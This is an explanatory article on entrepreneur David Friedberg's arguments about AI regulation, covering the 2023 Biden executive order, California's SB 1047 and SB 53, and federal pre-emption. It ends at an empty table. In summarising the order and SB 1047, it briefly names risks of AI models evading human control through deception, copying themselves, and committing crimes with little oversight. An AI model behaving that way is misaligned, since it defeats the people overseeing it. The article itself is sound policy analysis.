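# David Friedberg on AI regulation: the 2023 Biden executive order, state AI bills and his differences with David Sacks

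## Friedberg, the All-In podcast and what the 2023 order required

David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and podcast host, argues that government should punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and leave developers free to decide how they build it. In November 2023 he attacked President Biden's new executive order on AI for regulating "systems and methods", by which he meant how companies build, test or report on their models. Such rules apply before anyone is harmed. Since March 2026 he has sat on a council that advises President Trump on science and technology.

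Friedberg's background is in software and farming. He joined Google in March 2004 as one of its first 1,000 employees and worked on AdWords, its advertising platform. In 2006 he founded WeatherBill, which sold weather insurance online. He later renamed it The Climate Corporation and focused it on farmers, and in 2013 the seed company Monsanto agreed to buy it for about $1.1 billion. He now runs Ohalo, which uses gene editing to breed new crop varieties, and became its full-time chief executive the same month he attacked the order. He also has an indirect tie to Google, a large AI developer, because its parent company, Alphabet, financed The Production Board, the holding company in which he started Ohalo, and invested more in 2021.

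Friedberg is one of four hosts of *All-In*, a business and technology podcast that began in March 2020. David Sacks, a former PayPal executive and a partner in the investment firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's "AI and crypto czar". Chamath Palihapitiya founded and runs the investment firm Social Capital, and Jason Calacanis is an entrepreneur and early-stage investor. The show now has a presence in Washington as well as in Silicon Valley. In July 2025 it co-hosted the summit at which Trump gave the first major AI speech of his second term and signed several orders on AI. In September 2026, Basu (2026) described the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as an unlikely marriage of convenience that had lasted, in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

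Friedberg joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it has up to 24 members and advises the president; it does not make rules. Trump announced the first 13 members on 25 March 2026. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) describes them as volunteers from outside the federal government, almost all of them current or former chief executives of big technology companies, and names Sacks as the chair. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists Friedberg with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, whose companies have a direct stake in any rule on AI. The press has used different titles for Sacks. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, June 2026) treated the czar's job as over, while in September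 CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, still called him a top Trump adviser on AI.

The four speakers on *All-In* talk over one another, which makes the podcast a poor record of who said what. A machine-generated summary of their discussion of the 2023 order, on the website TubeGraph, lists several criticisms without naming the speakers, so an opinion aired on the podcast is not necessarily Friedberg's.

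### What an executive order can do

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It cannot create new legal duties for companies on its own, but it can tell officials to use powers that Congress has already given them. Many clauses in the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), therefore name an official and a deadline. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents that lists the order as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. That classification fairly describes most of the text, but it poorly describes the provision that mattered most to the makers of large models, a duty to report to the government.

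The duty concerned what section 3(k) calls a "dual-use foundation model". To count as one, a model had to meet every part of a definition:

- its developer trained it on broad data, and generally by self-supervision, meaning that the model learned by predicting parts of raw data without human labels;
- it had "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is its size;
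- people could apply it in a wide range of contexts;
- it performed very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety.

A model's size alone was therefore not enough to meet the definition. For the last part, the drafters gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards to stop ordinary users from reaching the dangerous capability did not exempt a model from the definition.

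### The duty to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to do so. TubeGraph's summary of the *All-In* discussion wrongly describes the order as calling primarily for voluntary action by technology companies. The order instructed the Secretary to impose a binding requirement on private firms under the Defense Production Act, an early Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

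A company had to report, on a continuing basis, its current and planned training work and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what it had done in response. Until the government published its own testing guidance, the company had to report the results of any tests it had run on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

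The order did not require companies to get government approval before training or releasing a model. A developer that filed its reports could go ahead without waiting for a response.

The duty applied above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and at 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures were temporary. The Secretary was to replace them with technical conditions and update those regularly.

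A second threshold applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with very fast internal connections. At that rate, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

### Size and computation are different things

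It is easy to read "tens of billions of parameters" and "10^26 FLOP" as two ways of putting the same limit. They measure different things, and neither was a limit: a company could exceed both, and then it owed reports. Researchers estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token in training. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

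Take a model with 70 billion parameters and train it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This model has tens of billions of parameters, so it meets the size criterion, but its training used only about a sixteenth of the computation that triggered a report. To reach that threshold, its developer would have had to train it on roughly 240 trillion tokens, or train a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters on the same data.

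The biological threshold could produce the opposite result. A model with 7 billion parameters is too small for the definition in section 3(k), but it reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The stopgap rule applied to "any model" above the threshold, so on a plain reading the developer would have had to file reports if the data were mainly biological sequences. The order left the Secretary to reconcile the definition with the stopgap rule.

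### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Section 4.2(c), on cloud computing, was a step further from binding any business, because it only told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations within 90 days. Under these, American companies that rent out computing power would have to report the customer and the training run when a foreign person used it to train a large model that could aid malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. A second set of proposed rules, due within 180 days, would require the American providers to ensure that those resellers checked their customers' identities.

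The authority for the cloud provider rules came from the president's emergency economic powers, not the Defense Production Act. The order bound the Commerce Department immediately, but it would bind cloud providers only if the department made its proposed regulation final.

### Guidance, labels and officers

Most of the remaining provisions that touched AI developers were work for civil servants.

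| Provision | What officials had to do | Force for private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming | Voluntary; the stated aim was to promote "consensus industry standards" |
| Labels on AI content | The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on methods such as watermarking, and then had to write guidance; the White House budget office was to tell agencies how to label official content | No duty to label anything |
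| Chief AI officers | The budget office was to have each agency appoint one, to coordinate the agency's own use of AI and manage the risks | None; the officers' remit was their own agency |
| Open-weight models | The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public and report to the president | None; no limit on releasing a model |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Section 4.6 of the order states that publishing the weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also lets people remove a model's safeguards. The order asked for advice on this trade-off but did not resolve it.

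Anyone who suspected that the order was a first step towards binding rules could point to some of its text. The clearest case is critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Agencies were to work NIST's existing guide to AI risk into their safety guidelines for the companies that run these systems, and then take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". The Secretary of Homeland Security was to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the training, release and use of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Government contractors would probably be affected too, because the budget office was to advise agencies on testing and documenting the AI they bought. These provisions laid the groundwork for rules that other officials, and in some cases Congress, would still have had to make.

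Regulatory capture, a charge that All-In was still discussing in August 2026, means that rules come to serve the established firms they govern, usually by keeping out new competitors. Reporting duties can have this effect because start-ups, unlike large companies, have no lawyers to spare. But the order's general reporting threshold was so high that it covered developers able to pay for enormous training runs, and small companies would mostly have stayed below it. Section 5.3 also told agencies to use their existing powers to promote competition in AI, stop dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals and open opportunities for small businesses. These stated intentions are weak evidence of the order's effects, though, and capture typically happens later, when officials write the detailed rules.

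### Revocation

The order lasted less than fifteen months. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked it along with 77 other Biden-era measures. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked it, gives no reason related to AI; its preamble is about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy. Work already under way did not end automatically. Trump told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. That March, he wrote to the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the cloud provisions had relied on, remained in effect.

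Biden's 2023 order also left states free to pass their own AI laws. It did not attempt pre-emption, in which a federal measure overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Trump took up the idea of a single national policy in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

In June 2026, Trump signed another order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. The new order expands national-security oversight of the most capable models on a voluntary basis, without requiring formal licensing or clearance.

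## Friedberg's case against the 2023 order, and how it has held up

Friedberg held this view before the order existed. In April 2023, on episode 124 of *All-In*, Palihapitiya proposed a new federal body for AI like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies can sell them. Friedberg replied that regulating what software people write was close to impossible. He said government could restrict what a company sells, as it does with a new drug, but could hardly police the work in the laboratory, and programmers could always leave the country. All-In Predictions' *E124* (2025), a page on a website that scores the hosts' forecasts, reports that he called international coordination naive because there are over 180 countries and "They're not all going to regulate together." In May he doubted that regulators could ever track which models were running on which machines,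 a forecast that All-In Predictions expects to judge between 2028 and 2033.

### What he said in episode 152

*All-In* released episode 152 on 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed the order. With Calacanis away, the other three hosts spent about 21 minutes on the subject, between segments on WeWork's expected bankruptcy and Silicon Valley's move to the political right, according to the running order in All-In's *E152* (2023).

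Friedberg's most reliably attributed remark is a forecast about the order's technical standards: "It's going to look like medieval literature in three years." He added that none of it would apply any more. All-In Predictions' *E152* (2025) credits him with the remark. The site's attributions appear to be machine-generated, but the conversation supports this one. About two minutes later, Palihapitiya told another host "I think that you're right" and said that the order would look medieval in two or three years. Calacanis was absent, so only Friedberg or Sacks could have been the source of the phrase.

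In TubeGraph's summary, the forecast is in the middle of what reads as one continuous argument, so the rest of that argument is very probably Friedberg's too. On this view, government should regulate outcomes, such as fraud or impersonation by software, but the order regulated how companies build software, using arbitrary standards, such as a model's size in parameters, that would soon be out of date. His evidence was the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Researchers published it in 2017, developers had widely adopted it by 2018, and five years later the technology had changed dramatically. If Washington kept telling American companies which methods they could use, developers in India, China and Singapore would pull ahead.

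Two other complaints followed Palihapitiya's reply, but the transcript does not identify who made them, and it could have been any of the three. One complaint was that a watermarking requirement infringed free speech, and the speaker asked what "AI content" could mean when so much media already passes through Photoshop or auto-tune. The order did not impose that requirement on private companies. The other complaint was that the order convicted AI of a "pre-crime". The speaker pointed out that nobody had issued an executive order to guide the microprocessor industry when people feared that personal computers would take jobs and invade privacy.

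### Did the order regulate methods?

The order did much less than Friedberg suggested. He described officials announcing "this is the size that the model can be", but the order set no maximum size and only required companies to report above the compute threshold. In a second TubeGraph summary of the episode, a speaker comes closer to the text, objecting that companies would have to report themselves once a model reached a certain number of parameters. The reporting requirement was actually triggered by the amount of computation.

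Friedberg's argument also relied on the chief AI officers whom the order placed in federal agencies. In TubeGraph's account, these officers would regulate the systems and methods of private software companies, but their actual job was to manage their own agency's use of AI. This plain misreading matters because the officers were the argument's main example of government intervening in private engineering.

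The order also addressed outcomes by encouraging independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to use their existing powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. Using a language model to commit fraud was already illegal in 2023, and the order encouraged the kind of enforcement Friedberg wanted.

Friedberg's complaint still has some merit. A company that has to disclose its safety tests and security arrangements will feel some pressure to have respectable ones, and the government was writing guidance on what respectable meant. These reports concern process, and companies owe them whether or not anyone has been hurt. "Systems and methods" was a reasonable description of where federal policy was heading, but it considerably exaggerated what the order required developers to do in November 2023.

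### Harm that punishment cannot undo

Punishing harmful outcomes works fairly well for fraud, because the victim is still alive, a court can order the money returned, and other fraudsters have a reason to hesitate. It works much less well for an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, the kinds of danger on which the order's definition of a dual-use model focused.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the general problem in 1984. Liability after the event is a poor tool when the person who causes harm could not pay for all of it, or would probably escape being sued. A worked example shows how the first of these goes wrong. Suppose that a company worth $1 billion plans to release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage:

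expected harm to society = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

expected loss to the company = 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

A $5 million safeguard that removes the risk is well worth the money for society but not for the company. Larger fines do not help, because the company cannot lose more than it has. The threat of prison also does little to deter a terrorist.

Palihapitiya had put a cruder version of this to Friedberg in April 2023. He imagined someone giving an AI agent an unpatched flaw in Windows and telling it to bring down a plane, and asked who would have checked the system before its release. Friedberg's own comparison with medicine is awkward for him here, because he accepted that a company must get a drug approved before selling it, which is regulation before any harm occurs. He objected to controls on writing and using software, but that does not by itself rule out controls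 on releasing a product to millions of people.

The best reply draws on the other half of Shavell's analysis, which is that liability has the advantage when companies know far more about a risk than officials do. Sacks made this point in the same April conversation when he said that regulators can run a double-blind trial on a drug, but nobody knew what the equivalent for AI would be. A regulator who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will either approve everything, which gives the public false comfort, or delay everything, which deprives people of useful products without making them safer. Friedberg's remarks about the speed of change strengthen this reply, because officials' knowledge becomes outdated along with the standards.

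This is a good argument against licensing. It is much weaker against the 2023 order, because companies can report test results before anyone agrees on what counts as passing, and officials who receive these reports for a few years should be better informed. An opponent can answer that reporting is how licensing begins. That may be right, but it is a prediction about later rules, and opponents could make the same case against those rules when someone proposed them. A defender of pure liability could also propose compulsory insurance, so that companies could pay for more of the damage. That is a fair suggestion, but such a requirement is itself a rule that applies before any harm.

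### The cost of compliance, and who pays it

Regulatory capture was a topic of episode 152. The hosts had heard the theory seven weeks earlier, in September 2023, when Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark spoke at the podcast's own conference, the All-In Summit. He called his talk *2,851 Miles*, after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, and based it on the economist George Stigler's claim that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. Gurley warned that the leading AI companies were asking for rules while open-source models threatened their business.

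The discussion of the order took up the same theme. A speaker in TubeGraph's second summary says that OpenAI, which had closed its own models, would gain from shutting out open-source rivals before they grew stronger. Palihapitiya suspected that anyone with influence over the drafters had got something written into the order. The show notes link to *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, an article in former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's newsletter, Hardcore Software. The article calls the order "a clear case of regulatory capture". The evidence does not show how much of this Friedberg said in the episode.

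Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, paperwork and testing staff whether it has twenty employees or twenty thousand. Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year.

| Developer's annual budget | Compliance cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| $10 billion | $2 million | 0.02% |

The burden on the start-up is proportionally a thousand times heavier. An established company might welcome such a rule despite the cost, because the rule hurts its challengers more. The $2 million figure is an illustration, and nobody has shown that the order's reports cost close to that much.

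A compute threshold changes the example, because the start-up in the first row could not afford the training run that would bring it under the rule. The Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, which was cheap for 2023, the computing costs about $140 million, and $2 million is 1.4% of that. A company that spends $140 million on one training run can afford a compliance team, and the order required nothing of its smaller rivals.

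So the simple version of the capture argument fails because of the threshold, but a narrower version holds up, and biology is the best example of it. By the same arithmetic, reaching the order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $140,000. A small biotechnology company could afford that, and it might then have owed the government reports designed with the largest AI laboratories in mind. This would have been a stronger example for Friedberg, who runs a biotechnology company, than the chief AI officers.

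Fixed thresholds also reach smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halves, so does the cost of reaching the threshold, and a rule written for the largest companies gradually covers mid-sized competitors unless regulators raise the threshold. The order required regular updates, but these would not reassure a critic who expects regulatory capture, because the large companies would advise on them.

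### "Medieval literature in three years"

The three-year period in Friedberg's forecast ended at the start of November 2026. All-In Predictions last scored the forecast in November 2025, when it was too early to judge.

By the due date the order no longer had legal force, but that should not count in Friedberg's favour. He had predicted that its standards would become obsolete. A new president can repeal an order whose standards are still usable, and Trump's repeal gave no technical reason.

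The order's most important standard, its threshold of 10^26 operations, has survived. All-In Predictions notes that the Commerce Department's later rule-making kept this figure, as did the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control plan that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration dropped. California's legislators were free to choose another measure, but they used the same number to define a frontier model in the vetoed SB 1047 and again in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

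The general threshold has also become more relevant to actual models, the opposite of what Friedberg said. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI systems, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was about five times higher, and in November 2023 it applied to no model that the public could use. Testimony to Congress that year put it two orders of magnitude above GPT-4, which looks much too high. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 exceeded the threshold several times over in February 2025. That same year, Epoch projected that about ten models would exceed it by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The exact figures are uncertain because the leading companies rarely publish their training computation, but the threshold would clearly have applied to a growing group of models.

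A model passed the biological threshold sooner. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times that threshold.

Friedberg has a better case if the question is whether the threshold still separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Between 2012 and 2023, according to research that All-In Predictions cites, the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If that pace continued for the 36 months of Friedberg's forecast, then:

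10^26 × 2^(−36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

An ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need less than a twentieth of that in late 2026. The slow end of the range gives about 1.7 × 10^25 operations and the fast end about 7 × 10^23, so all three estimates fall below the threshold. A developer could therefore build a model as capable as those the drafters worried about without having to report it. The calculation uses an average trend, which may not hold for the abilities that matter, such as help with weapons.

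A limit on training computation also doesn't measure the computation models use after training, and newer models gain much of their ability by working longer on each question. All-In Predictions reports that specialists had made this criticism of the order's approach by 2025.

The parameter count has aged worst, and this was the standard that Friedberg actually named. In April 2024, less than six months after the order, Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In Meta's own tests its chat version beat that of Llama 2 with 70 billion, on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The larger model fell within the order's "tens of billions" and the better one did not. The rule of thumb for training computation explains how this happened:

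Llama 2: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23

Llama 3: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

Meta used about the same amount of computation to train both models, but trained the smaller one on far more text. The smaller model was more capable, so ranking them by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order. Computation would have been a better guide, though it would still have rated them about equal.

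The forecast was right about the size criterion but wrong about the compute threshold, which was the part with legal force. "Medieval" is a poor description of a number that California put into law almost two years later. A fairer prediction would have been that the threshold would remain useful for identifying the biggest developers but get steadily worse at identifying every dangerous model.

### Did foreign rivals pull ahead?

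As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from American companies, namely Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. Neither India nor Singapore, the other countries named in the episode, has a leading model. At the start of the year, Trump officials Sacks and Michael Kratzios said in All-In's *Inside America's AI Strategy* (2026) that the United States was ahead in models, chips and chipmaking equipment.

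This does little to refute Friedberg, whose claim was conditional. He said America risked falling behind if government kept interfering with how companies build AI, and the order lasted less than fifteen months. Grok 3 came out a few weeks after the order was revoked. Companies did have to report training runs they were still planning, so the reporting rule had some effect, but it applied to so few models that it could hardly have made the country lose its lead. The order also streamlined immigration for people with critical AI skills, a benefit to the industry that came up in the episode.

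China is a more useful test, and its record does not fit the theory well. Since August 2023 it has required government approval before companies offer many generative models to the public, which is far stricter than anything in Biden's order. Yet by late 2025, according to All-In Predictions' page on episode 124, it was second only to the United States in the number of large models and led the world in downloads of open ones. China might have done better without the approvals, and American controls on chip exports complicate any comparison.

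His April 2023 remark about 180 countries has held up better. Governments have since signed declarations and a few treaties on AI, and the European Union has its own binding law, but no worldwide regime restricts the development of advanced models. An American rule still applies only within the United States, as Friedberg said it would. How far the country would fall behind by adopting one depends on how burdensome the rule is, and he never distinguished the burden of filing a report from that of waiting for permission.

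## State AI bills, from SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

In August 2024, ten months after Biden signed his order, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much more demanding measure by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have let the state sue AI developers over their safety precautions. The governor vetoed it, but several of its ideas returned in later state laws. Friedberg has cited the bill as an example of naive regulation.

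### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency was to update the computation thresholds every year from 2027. The dollar minimums would change only with inflation.

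The cost test would have kept smaller companies outside the bill as computing got cheaper. The bill would have covered a training run of 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour, which costs about $140 million, but not the same run at half that hourly price.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

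Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that committed what would be a serious crime if a human did it, while acting with little human oversight;
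- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, but the developer judged that risk and did not need official approval before release. The bill required the developer to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release and another every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor annually.

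The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court could also award damages or order the developer to change its practices. The bill's duties concerned methods, but its heaviest fines for developers depended mostly on outcomes.

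### Who fought the bill, and who gained from it

Many of the industry's biggest companies lobbied against SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters in which Meta said the bill would deter innovation and Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator complained of "vague language". OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill and supporting federal regulation.

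Elon Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill and that Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it. After Anthropic asked for changes, Wiener replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped a proposed regulator, although the final text still created a nine-member board to approve updated thresholds. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, Fortune (2024) reported. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position.

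The companies' positions on SB 1047 are hard to reconcile with the claim that established companies wrote such bills to protect themselves. Fortune (July 2024) described the fear that regulation would serve a few developers, and named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. Three of those five opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic supported it only after amendments. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, who had read the bill closely, rejected the idea that it was a ploy by incumbents.

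Opposition is weaker evidence of who would have gained. A large company may fight a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt smaller rivals more. Companies also take positions for reasons that have little to do with a bill's text. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* describes Anthropic as stuck between safety-conscious employees who wanted to support the bill and Amazon, which had concerns.

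The capture argument is strongest for open-weight models. The bill required a developer's safety plan to address the risk that other people would modify the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control modifications, but Meta could not control what people did with the Llama models after downloading them. The bill might therefore have favoured companies with closed models, such as OpenAI, even though OpenAI opposed it.

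### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the bill on 29 September in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that it used cost and computation to determine which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

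Friedberg had complained in 2023 that regulating models by size was arbitrary, and Newsom made a similar point in his message, using the right measurements. But Newsom also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He thought a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. Friedberg instead wants the law to punish harm when it happens, and wants Congress to stop states from writing their own rules.

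Newsom's reasoning also has a gap, because danger from small models would be a reason to extend the rules to some of them, not to leave the largest models without rules. His better point was that the state should study the evidence before choosing a test, and after the veto he convened a group of experts to do that.

### What Friedberg said about SB 1047

All of Friedberg's known comments on the bill came after the veto. In December 2024, on the All-In episode *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google’s AI comeback*, he asked Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, how Levie had reacted to Biden's proposals and the California bill. Friedberg said the bill had specified "the number of parameters in a model".

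The final text of SB 1047 sets no parameter count and mentions parameters only to define a model's weights. Friedberg may have been thinking of the 2023 order, whose definition did include a parameter count. He repeated the mistake on 4 July 2025, in All-In's *Big Beautiful Bill, Elon/Trump, Dollar Down Big, Harvard’s Money Problems, Figma IPO*. He said that a parameter count would have decided which models went through a regulatory review, and called this naive because it assumed that all AI consisted of language models. He gave robotics and self-driving cars as counterexamples. But the bill's definition covered any kind of AI model above its thresholds, and the bill did not have the state review models before their release.

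Levie raised a different objection in the December conversation. He feared developers would need "a whole council" to approve every release, because the government might sue them for hundreds of millions of dollars "if one person does something wrong with the model". He wondered whether Mark Zuckerberg would still release the next version of Llama under such a law. Levie worried much less about Biden's order, which he thought lacked enforcement power.

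He overstated the risk. Misuse by one person would not have been enough, because the attorney general would also have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules. A first fine could have reached $100 million only if the training run had used at least $1 billion of computing, although the developer could have owed damages as well. But Levie was right that a developer could not be sure in advance what a court would consider "reasonable care", and such uncertainty makes cautious companies release less.

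Levie's objection is also a problem for Friedberg, because Levie was worried about liability, which Friedberg would rely on in place of regulation. If a law made developers pay for every harm caused with their models, Zuckerberg would have even more reason to hold back Llama. Friedberg's approach avoids this only if the punishment falls mainly on the person who misuses a model, but then developers have little reason to take precautions.

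### The moratorium

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, through a provision in President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the provision by cutting the period to five years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

In the July episode, Friedberg called this his biggest disappointment in the negotiations over the bill. He said that he generally wanted states to govern themselves, but that AI services cross state lines and differing state rules on model development would make it practically impossible for companies like Google or OpenAI to serve customers nationwide. By his count, states had already passed about 70 AI laws and considered more than a thousand. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive who had criticised SB 1047, also regretted the decision in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful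 Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*.

Friedberg described the moratorium as federal pre-emption, but it would have blocked state rules for up to a decade without creating a national standard or requiring Congress to write one.

### SB 53 and the "regulation frenzy"

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

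Friedberg attacked the new law days later on All-In's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, in a segment listed as "State AI regulation frenzy". He compared it to making every factory report on its risk of a nuclear explosion, even if it handled no nuclear material. He said legislators had no idea how companies build or deploy AI models and were using reasonable-sounding language to gain control over a private market. He likened this to a California bill on hate speech and argued that officials in Alabama could have used such a law to suppress the civil rights movement.

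The factory comparison fits SB 53 poorly because the law applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, not to every software company, and these developers already test for the dangers in question. Wiener's office pointed out that the developers' own reports showed worrying jumps in capability across several categories of threat. The comparison with hate speech is weaker still, because SB 53 does not let officials decide what a model may say.

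Friedberg then turned to what states should do instead. Most of their bills, he said, set up oversight without defining a penalty for causing harm:

> "if your AI kills someone, you are going to jail"

In his view, the laws should say that, and existing civil and criminal statutes already covered much of the danger. He accused legislators of creating "approval systems" for private products, but SB 53 requires disclosure and does not make companies wait for the state's consent. Calacanis had made a similar mistake a few minutes earlier, when he compared SB 53 to Apple's App Store, where developers need permission to release an update.

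Friedberg wanted Congress to pass a law that set national standards and listed what states could and could not do, but he did not say what the standards should be. A single national rule would not necessarily bring the light regulation he also argued for. Requiring a federal licence for every large model, for example, would end the patchwork of state laws but be far more intrusive than SB 53.

The cost of a patchwork also depends on how many states regulate the same companies and how much their rules differ. Suppose that each state's system costs a developer $2 million a year, and take a company with annual revenue of $500 million:

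50 separate systems: 50 × $2 million = $100 million, or 20% of revenue

3 separate systems: 3 × $2 million = $6 million, or 1.2% of revenue

Fifty incompatible systems would be a serious burden, but three would only be a nuisance, and less of one if the company could use much of the same paperwork for each.

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025. It relies on lawsuits and funding cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Czar Sacks on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2025) questioned whether the administration could achieve by executive action what it had failed to get through Congress. In Hendrix's *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), guest Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, expected the order to fail in court.

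Friedberg has no known public comment on the order. It shares his aim, but two months earlier he had called for an act of Congress to achieve it. A president can tell government lawyers to challenge a state law, but the law stays in force unless a court blocks or Congress overrides it.

### The laws of 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have followed California. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the newer laws.

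| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
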